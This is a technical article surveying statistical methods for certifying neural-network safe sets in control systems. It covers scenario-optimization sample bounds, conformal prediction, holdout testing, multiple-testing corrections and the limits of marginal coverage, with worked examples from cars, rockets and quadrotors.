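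Wang and colleagues also allow rollouts that use an ordinary controller with a safety filter, instead of π̃ alone. A sample with no failures then supports a claim about the filtered system as a whole. The conclusion about V still holds because J ≤ V for any control policy.

### How many rollouts?

Lin and Bansal take their sample size from Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*:

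N ≥ (2/ε) ( ln(1/β) + d ).

For ε = 10⁻³, β = 10⁻¹⁶ and d = 1, this is 2,000 × (36.84 + 1), or 75,683 rollouts per round. Under the elementary bound, 36,823 are enough.

The difference arises because Campi and colleagues wanted an explicit formula for any number of variables. The binomial sum is tighter, but in general a user has to solve it for N numerically. With one variable, the sum has a single term, so the exact answer is just as easy to calculate. The larger sample of 75,683 clean rollouts supports a stronger claim than Lin and Bansal make. At the same β, the violation rate is at most 4.9 × 10⁻⁴. If ε stays at 10⁻³, β falls to about 10⁻³³.

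Doubling the sample matters more when the test has to run during flight. Smith and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001 to keep the sample small enough for a drone that updates its controls every 0.1 seconds. The longer formula gave N = 158. The elementary bound requires only 66 rollouts without a failure to support the same claim, and 158 would lower ε to about 0.043 at the same β.

The two probabilities have very different effects on the sample size. These are the numbers of clean rollouts that the elementary bound requires:

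| Violation rate ε | β = 10⁻³ | β = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 688 | 3,666 |
| 10⁻³ | 6,905 | 36,823 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 69,075 | 368,396 |

Making β smaller by thirteen powers of ten multiplies the sample by about 5.3. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies it by ten.

If a fraction ε of the set is unsafe, the chance that every draw misses the unsafe part is multiplied by 1 − ε with each additional draw, so it shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. At ε = 10⁻³, about 2,300 more draws make β ten times smaller, whether it started at 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹⁵.

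The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, because a draw has to land in an unsafe region to detect it, and for a region that fills a fraction ε of the set this takes 1/ε draws on average. A bound of one in a billion would need about 37 billion clean rollouts at β = 10⁻¹⁶, and still about 7 billion at β = 10⁻³. A high confidence level by itself is therefore weak evidence of safety, since lowering β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁶ takes only about five times as many rollouts.

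### Four learned sets put to the test

Lin and Bansal ran the loop with N = 75,683 on several systems. After each run below, they drew a million new states from the corrected set and simulated π̃ from each to see how often it still failed. For the car that must avoid a disc, they could also compare the result with a grid solution.

Lin and Bansal first deliberately undertrained the car's network, stopping after 8,000 steps instead of 100,000. The loop ended after four rounds with δ̂ = 0.3728. A state now counted as safe only if its learned margin exceeded 0.37 m, which is more than the radius of the disc. In the slices they plotted, the corrected unsafe region covered all of the true one, while the uncorrected region had missed part of it. In the fresh test, three states per million failed.

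Most of this network's errors occurred when the car's heading was close to 180 degrees. The shift is the same everywhere, so it also removed many safe states at headings where the network had been almost right. Correcting each region separately can avoid some of this loss.

A second network for the same car received the full training and treated the heading as periodic, so 0 and 360 degrees meant the same direction. Its correction was δ̂ = −0.0016, which slightly enlarged the claimed set because the uncorrected network was slightly too conservative. The fresh test found 32 failures per million above this level, so the ideal correction δ* must be higher than −0.0016. If 32 per million is the true rate, a batch of 75,683 contains 2.4 failures on average and none about 9% of the time. The last batch, which had none, was therefore somewhat lucky, but the measured rate is still only about one-thirtieth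 of the bound of 1,000 per million.

In the nine-dimensional problem with three cars, the correction removed 26% of the claimed safe set. In the fresh test, five states per million still led to a collision.

The fourth system is a rocket with six state variables: two for position, two for velocity, and one each for heading and rate of rotation. It has to reach a landing zone, so here the safe states are those from which it can. The signs in the algorithm are reversed, and the loop lowers the level from +∞ instead of raising it from −∞. Again, five states per million failed in the fresh test.

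Lin and Bansal suggest that the correction removed 26% of the set for the three cars, and none for the well-trained single car, because learned value functions are less accurate in higher dimensions. The evidence for this is weak. They report only one network for the nine-dimensional system, and because the correction is based on failures of π̃, it also removes safe states from which π̃ steers badly. They also trained a network for a version of the single car that has to reach the disc, and there the correction removed 10% of the set, although the system has only three state variables.

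The failure rates in the fresh tests are a poor measure of network quality. The sabotaged network's set had a lower rate than the well-trained one's, 3 per million against 32. The rate depends mainly on the sample size. If the cut is based on a single batch of N states, on average at most 1/(N + 1) of the sampled states both fail and lie above the cut, which is about 13 per million for N = 75,683. The measured rates of 3, 32, 5 and 5 per million are of that order. The guaranteed rate is 76 times as high as 13 per million. A factor of about 37 comes from the choice of β = 10⁻¹⁶, and the remaining factor of two from the loose formula. The size of the correction and the volume it removes are better measures of network quality.

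More testing makes this loss larger, because the highest failing value in the sample tends to rise with N. A bigger N therefore gives a stricter ε for a smaller set. A single failing state with a high learned value removes every state with a lower value, even if nearly all of those states are safe. In their 2023 paper, Lin and Bansal describe this sensitivity to outliers as the method's main weakness. The loop can only certify a set if its last batch of samples contained no failures, so it can't accept a few failures in exchange for a slightly weaker bound.

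## What if some sampled states fail?

A learned set in which one state in ten thousand fails may be good enough for its purpose, but a large sample from it will almost always contain failures. To certify such a set, the tester has to count the failures instead of shrinking the set until none remain.

### A bound that counts failures

Let p again be the fraction of the claimed set from which π̃ fails, and suppose that the tester fixed the set before sampling. The number of failures among N independent draws follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of seeing at most k of them is

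B(k; N, p) = Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

The probability B(k; N, p) of seeing at most k failures in N samples falls as p rises. After counting k failures, the tester finds the ε at which B(k; N, ε) equals β and reports that p is at most ε. If p were larger than ε, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures would be below β.

Both k and the reported ε vary from sample to sample, but the probability that the reported ε is smaller than the true p is at most β. This error occurs only if B(k; N, p) is below β, which holds only for the lowest values of k. The combined probability of those values is below β.

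For k = 0, the sum has one term, (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is the bound for a sample with no failures. Two failures in 1,000 rollouts give ε = 0.63% at 95% confidence. Making up for a few failures takes relatively few extra rollouts. At ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the required number of rollouts is 36,823 with no failures, about 40,550 with one, and about 63,400 with ten.

Campi and Garatti arrived at the same sum in 2011, in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*. They let the designer drop r of the N sampled constraints to get a better solution. For d variables, the solution violates a new constraint with probability above ε in at most a fraction

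C(r + d − 1, r) · B(r + d − 1; N, ε)

of all samples. With one variable the factor in front is 1, and B(r; N, ε) remains. Lin and Bansal brought this result to learned safe sets in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, treating each failing state as a dropped constraint.

In their nine-dimensional example with three cars, they drew 3,684,118 states from a claimed set, and π̃ failed from 731 of them, or 0.0198%. At β = 0.1 the bound gives ε = 2.08 × 10⁻⁴, so at least 99.979% of the set is safe with 90% confidence. With β = 10⁻¹⁶ the figure would be 99.973%. The sample size is the number of rollouts without failures needed for ε = 10⁻⁵ at β = 10⁻¹⁶, so if none had failed, the sample would have certified 99.999% of the set as safe.

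Lin and Bansal then computed the bound for many levels δ, with β fixed at 10⁻¹⁶. The set from their earlier loop had a volume of 0.56 and an assurance of 99.999%. Accepting an assurance of 99.974% raised the volume to 0.81.

The set grows by 45%, while the fraction that may be unsafe grows 26-fold. Because the inner set has hardly any failures, nearly all of the permitted unsafe volume, 0.81 × 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, may lie in the added 0.25. The safety bound for the added states alone is then only about 99.92%, lower than for the whole set.

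When failures are counted, more rollouts bring ε closer to each set's true failure rate, so larger sets can meet a given target. In the loop, by contrast, more rollouts shrink the set. With a target of 99.968%, Lin and Bansal found that the certified volume rose with N and then levelled off.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a machine learning method for attaching error rates to predictions. Its *split* form uses one part of the data to train a model and a separate *calibration sample* to set a threshold. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) calls this form inductive. For a learned safe set, the network is already trained, and fresh rollouts serve as the calibration sample.

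The method needs a *score*, a number that is high when a case goes badly. It then works as follows:

1. Choose an error rate α.
2. Compute the scores of N calibration cases and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score with rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up, as the threshold q̂. This is the *quantile*.
4. Predict that the score of a new case will be at most q̂.

The probability that this prediction is right is called the *coverage*, and it is at least 1 − α if the new case comes from the same distribution as the others. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. With N = 99 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score, and the new score has a 95% probability of landing in one of the first 95 of 100 places. This guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the model or the shape of the distribution.

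Lin and Bansal use −J as the score, so deeper collisions score higher and a score of zero or more is a failure. If the 95th of 99 scores is −0.10 m, a new rollout stays at least 0.10 m clear of failure with probability 95%. To bound the probability of failure itself, they choose the rank that makes q̂ the highest negative score. With k failures, this is rank N − k, which corresponds to α = (k + 1)/(N + 1).

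*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the gap between the learned value Ṽ(x) and the margin J(x) that the learned policy achieves. Suppose the score is Ṽ(x) − J(x). Any state with Ṽ above q̂ and a score of at most q̂ has J > 0, so q̂ can serve as a level shift. But α is then a share of all sampled states, not only of those claimed safe. If only a fifth of the sampled states have Ṽ > q̂, the share of states claimed safe that fail may be as high as 5α.

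### The average sample and the sample in hand

The 95% in the example is an average over calibration samples as well as over new cases. A tester has only one calibration sample, and the threshold computed from it may be too low.

We can calculate how much the coverage varies. Let r, fixed in advance, be the number of calibration scores above the threshold, and let q be the level that a new score exceeds with probability ε. The true error rate exceeds ε when the threshold lies below q, which happens when at most r of the N scores exceed q. The number of scores above q is binomial, so this has probability B(r; N, ε). Equivalently, for continuous scores, the true error rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and N − r.

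In the example r is 4. The true error rate averages 5%, but for about 9.5% of calibration samples it is above 8%.

Vovk proved this guarantee for the sample in hand, which he calls training conditional. Researchers now usually call it calibration-conditional, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes it as an increasingly popular line of work. Vovk also gives a simpler formula, in which a threshold set for an average rate α has a true rate of at most

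α + √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − β. For rates as small as those of safe sets, it is too crude. With α = 732/3,684,119, the rate that matches the three-car sample, and β = 0.1, it gives 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ from the binomial sum. A third formula in the same paper gives 2.16 × 10⁻⁴.

An experiment by Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, shows how much the two guarantees can differ. They fitted an ellipse around the simulated end states of a chaotic oscillator and adjusted it using 1,047 further runs, with a permitted error rate of 5%. The average (conformal) guarantee allows 51 of these runs to fall outside the ellipse. A scenario bound with β = 10⁻⁹ allowed only 6, and the conformal correction shrank the ellipse sixteen times as much as the scenario correction did.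 The limit of 6 comes from a conservative explicit formula, and the binomial sum would allow 15. Most of the difference remains, because a guarantee that holds on average over samples is much weaker than one that fails for one sample in a billion.

### Conformal prediction as a scenario program

The binomial sum appears in both theories because a conformal threshold solves a scenario program. Consider the problem

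minimise g subject to sᵢ ≤ g for all but r of the N scores sᵢ.

The best choice is to drop the r highest scores, which makes the highest remaining score the solution. This score equals q̂ when r = ⌊(N + 1)α⌋ − 1. The program has one variable, so Campi and Garatti's theorem bounds the chance of a bad threshold by B(r; N, ε). Lin and Bansal proved that this result is equivalent to Vovk's, since the cumulative probabilities of a Beta distribution are binomial sums.

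O'Sullivan and colleagues also used this program to derive the average guarantee, which is that a new score exceeds the threshold with probability (r + 1)/(N + 1) on average. Conversely, they used conformal prediction to prove a result about scenario programs with more variables. Their score measures how badly a sample violates the solution. A new sample violates the solution only if it would be a support constraint once added to the others. If N + 1 samples always have d support constraints, the new sample is one of them with probability d/(N + 1), by symmetry. For example, three points determine the narrowest strip around 1,650 random points, so a new point falls outside the strip with probability 3/1,651 on average, or 0.18%.

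*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization: Discarded Constraints and Modular Risk Allocation* (Calafiore, 2026) extends this argument to programs that drop samples. A new sample can violate the design only if it would be dropped or needed to determine the design if it were added to the original N samples. The average violation rate is therefore at most (r + d)/(N + 1). The proof doesn't need convexity, but it needs a stable rule for dropping samples, meaning that removing a sample that is neither dropped nor needed leaves the design unchanged. This result bounds only the average violation rate and gives no confidence level for the particular set of samples drawn.

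Calafiore's second result combines several guarantees. If test j bounds its violation rate by εⱼ with confidence 1 − βⱼ, then with confidence at least 1 − Σ βⱼ, the probability of violating at least one requirement is at most Σ εⱼ. This follows from the *union bound*, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The result holds even if the tests depend on one another.

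In Calafiore's example, a controller predicts four steps ahead and calibrates an error margin for each step from 120 runs. The permitted rates of exceeding these margins sum to 0.22, with confidence between 0.91 and 0.93 depending on how the total is split among the steps. Allowing more risk at the later steps gave an average control input of 0.349 and broke the output limit in 1.7% of cases. Allowing less risk there reduced the average input to 0.237 and the violations to 0.25%. The measured rate of exceeding the margin at one or more steps was about 0.06, well below the bound of 0.22. One joint calibration for all four steps gave slightly tighter margins. A rollout of a safe set is already a joint test, because J takes the worst margin over all times and all pairs of vehicles. The union bound is more useful when separate teams or simulators test different requirements.

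The equivalence also gives a way to calibrate more than one number. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats ordinary conformal predictors as the one-parameter case of scenario programs with removed outliers, and *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses scenario theory to calibrate several variables together. Calibrating more variables loosens the bound through the extra factor in Campi and Garatti's theorem. With 731 dropped constraints, 3,684,118 samples and β = 0.1, a second variable would raise ε from 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.27 × 10⁻⁴.

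### Is the Beta distribution right?

Lin and Bansal state their conformal result as a theorem that, given k failures among N samples, the safe fraction of the claimed set is distributed as Beta(N − k, k + 1). The theorem is wrong as stated, because a set fixed in advance has an unknown safe fraction, 1 − p, that doesn't vary from sample to sample.

The error comes from the choice of rank. In conformal prediction, the tester fixes the rank and lets the threshold vary with the sample, but here the threshold is effectively fixed at zero and the rank N − k varies. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak point out that α must not depend on the data and call Lin and Bansal's use of k incorrect. O'Sullivan and colleagues make the same objection to the scenario version, since the theorem about dropped samples requires the number dropped to be fixed beforehand.

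The problem is clearest in the average guarantee. Lin and Bansal conclude from the theorem that a new state is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). Suppose p is 2% and N is 100. If the sample has zero or one failure, which happens about 40% of the time, the formula gives a value above the true probability of 98%. The formula is below the true probability only on average over many samples.

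A Bayesian could still defend the Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. It is exactly the posterior for the safe fraction s after k failures if the prior density is proportional to 1/s. But the statement then describes a degree of belief that depends on the prior, and a guarantee that holds for any distribution is supposed to avoid that dependence.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak repair the conformal argument with a union bound. The count k can take N + 1 values, so they prove the guarantee for each value with confidence 1 − β/(N + 1), which makes all of them hold together with confidence 1 − β. In 50 trials with β = 10⁻⁹, the correction raised the average ε from 0.0226 to 0.0280 with 1,500 samples, and from 0.0073 to 0.0084 with 15,000. For the three-car sample at β = 0.1, it would lower the assurance from 99.979% to 99.976%.

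A fixed set doesn't need this repair, because the direct binomial argument treats k as random from the start. That argument gives the same inequality that Lin and Bansal use to calculate ε, so their figure of 99.979% is correct, although the Beta theorem does not justify it. The same applies to Wang and colleagues' 2026 tutorial, which gives the inequality as the standard test and attributes its proof to split conformal prediction.

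### The holdout method

For a set fixed in advance, the calculation gives the standard exact upper confidence limit for a binomial proportion. Machine learning researchers call the procedure the *holdout method*. They keep some data out of training, count the errors on it and invert the binomial sum. In Vovk's comparison, the conformal bound uses roughly αN, the number of errors expected at the chosen rate, while the holdout bound uses the number observed.

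*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport et al., 2025) compares the holdout method with a more elaborate scenario method called wait-and-judge. Both methods estimate the region that a system can reach by fitting a shape around simulated end states. Wait-and-judge fits the shape to every sample, then removes the samples one at a time and solves the problem again to see which ones support the solution. The holdout method fits the shape to some of the samples and tests it on the rest. The comparison used 3,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁹ for each method.

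| System | Method | Samples for fitting / testing | ε | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic oscillator | Holdout | 1,500 / 1,500 | 0.018 | 10–15 seconds |
| Chaotic oscillator | Wait-and-judge | 3,000 / none | 0.035 | 22 minutes |
| Six-variable quadrotor | Holdout | 1,000 / 2,000 | 0.019 | 35–50 seconds |
| Six-variable quadrotor | Wait-and-judge | 3,000 / none | 0.051 | 5.5 hours |

These are the best splits for the holdout method. With only ten samples left for testing, ε was 0.874 for both systems, which is the value for ten samples with no failures. Splitting the data is a real disadvantage when data are scarce. For a learned safe set, though, the tester can usually simulate as many new rollouts as the budget allows, so no training data has to be held out.

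### Choosing the set after seeing the sample

The binomial limit holds only if the tester fixes the set before seeing any outcomes. To trade volume against assurance, Lin and Bansal plot k and ε for many levels, and the user chooses a level after seeing the results. A user who picks the most attractive point is more likely to pick a level whose sample was lucky.

The union bound again gives a repair. If the tester lists m levels in advance and calculates each limit at β/m, all m limits hold together with confidence 1 − β, and the tester may then choose any level for any reason. The cost grows only with the logarithm of m:

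| Levels tried | ε for 731 failures in 3,684,118, overall β = 0.1 | Clean rollouts for ε = 10⁻³, overall β = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ | 36,823 |
| 10 | 2.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 39,125 |
| 100 | 2.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 41,426 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 × 10⁻⁴ | 43,728 |

Comparing many levels is a practical reason to use a very small β. Even if Lin and Bansal compared 1,000 levels at β = 10⁻¹⁶ each, the chance that any limit is wrong is at most 10⁻¹³. Correcting for these comparisons barely changes their trade from 0.56 to 0.81.

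Repeated rounds of sampling need the same treatment, even if every round uses fresh draws. After m rounds, the chance that some bad set has passed is at most mβ. A tester who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can use β/2 in the first, β/4 in the second, and so on, since these add up to no more than β. At ε = 10⁻³, each further round then needs about 690 more clean rollouts than the one before. The count must cover every set tested, including those from retrained networks.

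*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as testing many hypotheses. Its method controls a *risk*, the average of some loss. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the probability of a wrong prediction as an example, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The failure rate of a claimed set is also a risk of this kind, with a loss of 1 for a state that fails and 0 otherwise.

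For each level δⱼ, the null hypothesis is that more than a fraction ε of the set fails. If kⱼ of the Nⱼ states sampled from that set fail, B(kⱼ; Nⱼ, ε) is a valid *p-value*, meaning that when the hypothesis is true, it falls below any number β with probability at most β. Rejecting every hypothesis whose p-value is at most β/m applies the union bound again, and is called the Bonferroni correction.

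*Learn then Test* also offers a method that avoids the division by m. The tester orders the levels before seeing any outcomes, normally from the highest δ to the lowest, so that the smallest and presumably safest set comes first. Each test uses the full β, and the tester stops at the first level that does not pass. The procedure can certify a bad set only if the first bad set in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most β, however many levels are tested.

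Lin and Bansal's loop runs in the opposite direction, from the whole region towards smaller sets, so it may test several bad sets, any of which could pass. Starting from the small sets removes this problem, but one unlucky result near the start ends the search, even if larger sets would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points that share β between them. In their experiments, testing in a fixed order certified more than the Bonferroni correction did.

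With the scenario approach, the tester can also choose δ from the data without a list of levels, by fixing the number of tolerated failures r in advance. The tester draws N states from the whole region X, simulates them all, and sets δ to the (r + 1)-th highest learned value among the failing states. The sample then has r failures above δ. Choosing δ this way is a one-variable program with r dropped constraints, so the share of X that fails and has a learned value above δ is at most ε with confidence 1 − B(r; N, ε). With a million draws, r = 100 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, ε is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the claimed set fills half of X, the bound on the failure rate within it is 4.1 × 10⁻⁴.

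## What does "99.99% safe" promise, and what does it leave out?

A tester who fixes a claimed set in advance and sees no failure in 368,396 rollouts can call the set 99.99% safe at β = 10⁻¹⁶. This means that if a starting state is drawn from the claimed set with the same distribution as in the test, and the simulated system follows π̃ until the time horizon T, the system enters the failure set with probability at most 10⁻⁴. Most studies draw uniformly, although Lin and Bansal allow any distribution over the claimed set in their bound for samples with failures.

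The probability in this statement comes only from drawing the starting state at random. Without disturbances, the dynamics and the policy determine everything that happens after that, so a given state either leads to failure or doesn't. A car that starts in a false-safe state will crash, even if 99.99% of the set is safe.

The percentage also applies to a single start. If the failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁴, a system that starts 10,000 times from independently drawn states fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

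The bound also covers only the time horizon of the test, which is one second for Jang and Xiao's quadrotor. Suppose the quadrotor is 1.8 m above the floor and sinking at 2 m/s. If it brakes at its limit of 1 m/s², it is still 0.3 m above the floor after one second, so it counts as safe. But it needs 2 m to stop, so it hits the floor about 0.4 seconds later. Applying the bound twice doesn't cover two seconds, because the states the system reaches after the first second no longer follow the distribution that the tester sampled.

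A worst-case certificate would guarantee that no state in the claimed set is unsafe. Sampling can't provide that guarantee by making ε smaller, because ε = 0 would take infinitely many rollouts. Both worst-case and sampling-based claims are about the simulated system, so an error in the simulator can invalidate them for the real one.

### Why the number of variables drops out

If 10⁻⁴ of the states fail, the chance of 368,396 rollouts without a failure is (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁶⁸³⁹⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁶, whether each sampled state has three variables or nine. But the number of variables affects what an unsafe fraction of 10⁻⁴ can look like. For example, the claimed set could be a cube with sides of length 1 that contains a ball-shaped unsafe region.

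| State variables | Volume of a ball of radius 0.05 | Average draws needed to hit it once | Radius of a ball of volume 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,910 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 12 million | 0.16 |
| 9 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹² | 155 billion | 0.31 |
| 12 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.45 |

In a three-dimensional unit cube, a bound of 10⁻⁴ on the unsafe volume rules out an unsafe ball of radius 0.05. In nine dimensions, the same bound allows about 15 million such balls, or a single ball with a diameter more than 60% of the cube's width.

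Better analysis of the same random draws cannot get around this. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves, for a different kind of system, that no rule can reliably detect a violation rate ν with far fewer than 1/ν samples. A directed search can sometimes find a region where violations occur that random draws miss.

Random sampling is unlikely to find a ball-shaped error, because a state lies inside the ball only if all nine variables are close to particular values. An error that has a radius of 0.05 in three variables and extends over the full range of the other six fills 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ of the cube, so the bound rules it out. Some learned value functions do have errors that extend in this way. For example, Lin and Bansal's undertrained network for a single car was wrong mainly at headings near 180 degrees. A sample with no errors is therefore good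 evidence against errors that depend on few variables, but weak evidence against errors that require a particular combination of many.

### Where the system spends its time

How much a small unsafe region matters depends on how often the system goes there. Let s(x) be the density from which the tester sampled, q(x) the density with which the system visits states in operation, and F the part of the claimed set from which π̃ fails. If q is nowhere more than c times s, then

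failure rate in operation = ∫ over F of q(x) dx = ∫ over F of (q(x)/s(x)) · s(x) dx ≤ c · ε.

A system that operates uniformly within one thousandth of the claimed set's volume has c = 1,000. With ε = 10⁻⁴, up to 10% of the states it visits may be unsafe.

In nine dimensions, a system can easily stay within a thousandth of the volume. It does so if each of the nine variables stays within 46% of its range, because 0.46⁹ is about 0.001. If each stays within a tenth of its range, the system uses only 10⁻⁹ of the volume. That share is far below ε, so every state the system visits could be unsafe without contradicting the test.

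The 10% is an upper limit, which the system reaches only if all the unsafe states lie where it operates. If they are spread evenly over the claimed set, the rate in operation stays at 10⁻⁴. The uniform test can't distinguish these cases. To bring the limit in that thousandth down to 10⁻⁴ by uniform sampling, the tester needs ε = 10⁻⁷ and about 368 million clean rollouts at β = 10⁻¹⁶. Sampling directly from the thousandth takes 368,396 clean rollouts, but the tester has to know where that region is.

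### Filters act at the boundary

A safety filter tends to depend on the network most in the states where the network is least reliable. Errors in Ṽ have no effect while the ordinary controller is operating well inside the claimed set, but they matter at the boundary, where the filter hands control to π̃. Deglurkar and colleagues direct their samples towards the boundary because they expect the model to be wrong most often there. In one large room that Jang and Xiao plot, the only trajectories that end in collision under their network's policy start near the boundary of its claimed set.

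Jang and Xiao also measured collision rates separately for claimed states within half a metre of a sphere. The table compares their network with PCR+ExactBC, a method that takes the raw positions and sizes of up to six spheres as input. The sparse rooms measure 8 by 8 metres and hold up to six spheres. The dense rooms hold 10 to 14, and the large rooms are the 24-metre ones.

| Rooms | Network | Collisions from all claimed states | Collisions from within 0.5 m of a sphere |
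|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Jang and Xiao | 0.010% | 0.3% |
| Sparse | PCR+ExactBC | 0.11% | 1.34% |
| Dense | Jang and Xiao | 0.13% | 0.5% |
| Dense | PCR+ExactBC | 0.49% | 2.0% |
| Large | Jang and Xiao | 0.021% | 0.4% |
| Large | PCR+ExactBC | 0.16% | 1.1% |

In the sparse rooms, the rate for Jang and Xiao's network is about 30 times as high near a sphere as overall. The ratio is only about 4 in the dense rooms, presumably because a larger share of states there is close to a sphere. Distance to a sphere is only a rough substitute for distance to the boundary, because a quadrotor flying away from a nearby sphere may be well inside the safe set. The rate at handover could therefore be higher than the rates in the table.

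A simplified example shows how the filter's timing affects the rate. Let the claimed set be a nine-dimensional ball of radius 1, with all its unsafe states in a thin layer at the surface that makes up 10⁻⁴ of the volume. Suppose the filter checks the state at intervals, and its handovers are spread evenly through the outermost 0.6% of the radius. This shell contains about 5.3% of the volume, so 0.19% of the handovers come too late. If the filter checks ten times as often, handovers can be confined to the outermost 0.06%, and 1.9% of them come too late. Handing over earlier, at a level somewhat above δ, avoids the unsafe layer but causes more interventions.

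### Coverage on average and at every state

Statisticians call this the difference between marginal and conditional coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain it with a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. With 95% *marginal* coverage, the range is right for 95% of patients on average, but it could be wrong for every patient under 25 if it is right often enough for the others. With 95% *conditional* coverage, the range has a 95% chance of being right for each patient, given that patient's age, history and symptoms.

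Every bound on a learned safe set so far is marginal in this sense, averaging over states instead of patients. This includes Vovk's guarantee for the sample in hand, which is also called "conditional" but fixes only the calibration sample and still averages over new states.

Conditional coverage cannot be usefully guaranteed without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues restate the known result that if a method guarantees it for every distribution, its prediction ranges have infinite expected length at almost every point that has no probability of its own. The argument, roughly, starts with a patient whose exact measurements no earlier patient shared. A second distribution could match the first everywhere except in a tiny neighbourhood of those measurements, where it produces completely different outcomes. A finite sample will almost certainly contain nobody from that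 neighbourhood, so the data look the same under both distributions. Since the guarantee applies to both, the range has to allow for both outcomes, and by the same argument for any outcome at all. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median.

Without disturbances, conditional coverage is even more demanding. Each state either fails or doesn't, so 99.99% at every state means 100% at every state, which is a worst-case certificate. A tester can check any one state by simulating it, but to be right about all states for any system, a method would have to reject every state it hasn't simulated.

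If we assume that J changes only slowly between nearby states, a rollout with a comfortable margin proves that a whole neighbourhood is safe. But the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover the state space grows rapidly with the number of variables. Covering the nine-dimensional unit cube with balls of radius 0.05 takes at least 155 billion balls.

Barber and colleagues also study a compromise that requires an error rate of at most α within every group that makes up at least a share ρ of the population. Any method with a marginal error rate of αρ achieves this, because even if all its errors fell into one such group, they would make up at most αρ/ρ = α of it. This is the density-ratio bound with c = 1/ρ. For example, 99.5% marginal coverage is enough to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Barber and colleagues prove that if the groups can have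 any shape, no method does essentially better on the expected length of its ranges.

Better methods exist when the groups come from a restricted family. Barber and colleagues calibrate a threshold for each group in the family and give a new case the strictest threshold among the groups that contain it. To work well, this method needs a sample that is large compared with v/ρ, where v is the family's VC dimension, a measure of how complicated its sets are. For balls in d variables, v is d + 1, which grows only slowly with d, but the share ρ of a ball of fixed radius shrinks exponentially.

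The simplest family is a fixed division of the claimed set into regions. Halving the range of each of nine variables gives 512 regions. To certify ε = 10⁻⁴ in every region at an overall β of 10⁻¹⁶, the tester needs about 431,000 clean rollouts per region, or 221 million in total. If the regions have equal volume, a single uniform test of the whole set at ε = 10⁻⁴/512 needs 189 million and also covers every other region of that size. Dividing the set therefore saves no rollouts, but it allows a separate level δ for each region.

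### Testing where the system operates

The most direct remedy is to sample from the distribution the system will face in use. A tester can simulate whole missions with the ordinary controller and the filter in place, and count those that end in failure. If the missions start from independent draws, the binomial bound applies unchanged. Alternatively, the tester can record the state at the first handover of each mission and simulate π̃ from there. Taking only one state per mission keeps the samples independent, which successive states of the same mission would not be.

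The result then depends on everything that shapes a mission, including the traffic, the starting points and the ordinary controller. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), which tests a neural safety filter for robots that interact with others, describes its conformal guarantees as distributional, not worst-case. They assume that the robot's actions don't change the distribution, and they may fail when interaction does change it. The paper suggests falling back on a more conservative filter when the robot can't reliably infer what others will do.

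Even without other agents, a filter can change its own operating distribution. If a test reveals too many failures and the tester raises δ, the filter hands over earlier and the system visits different states. The old sample no longer represents the system's behavior, so the tester has to simulate new missions.

### Reweighting and robust thresholds

When new samples are unavailable or hard to get, a tester can reuse old ones with weighted conformal prediction. This method gives each calibration case the weight q(x)/s(x), so that states more common in operation count for more. The tester then sets the threshold so that the scores above it carry a share α of the total weight, whereas an ordinary quantile counts all cases equally.

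Reweighting requires the density ratio and adds no information about the operating region. If the system uses a thousandth of the volume, about 3,700 of Lin and Bansal's 3.7 million three-car samples would fall in that region. Even if none of these failed, they would support only ε = 1% at β = 10⁻¹⁶. If a simulator is available, drawing new states from the region itself is better. Reweighting is more useful for recorded data.

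*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested reweighting as a repair for classifiers that may decline to answer. In one test, on requests to a virtual assistant, the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 0.753 when the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%. Reweighting with the exact ratios brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

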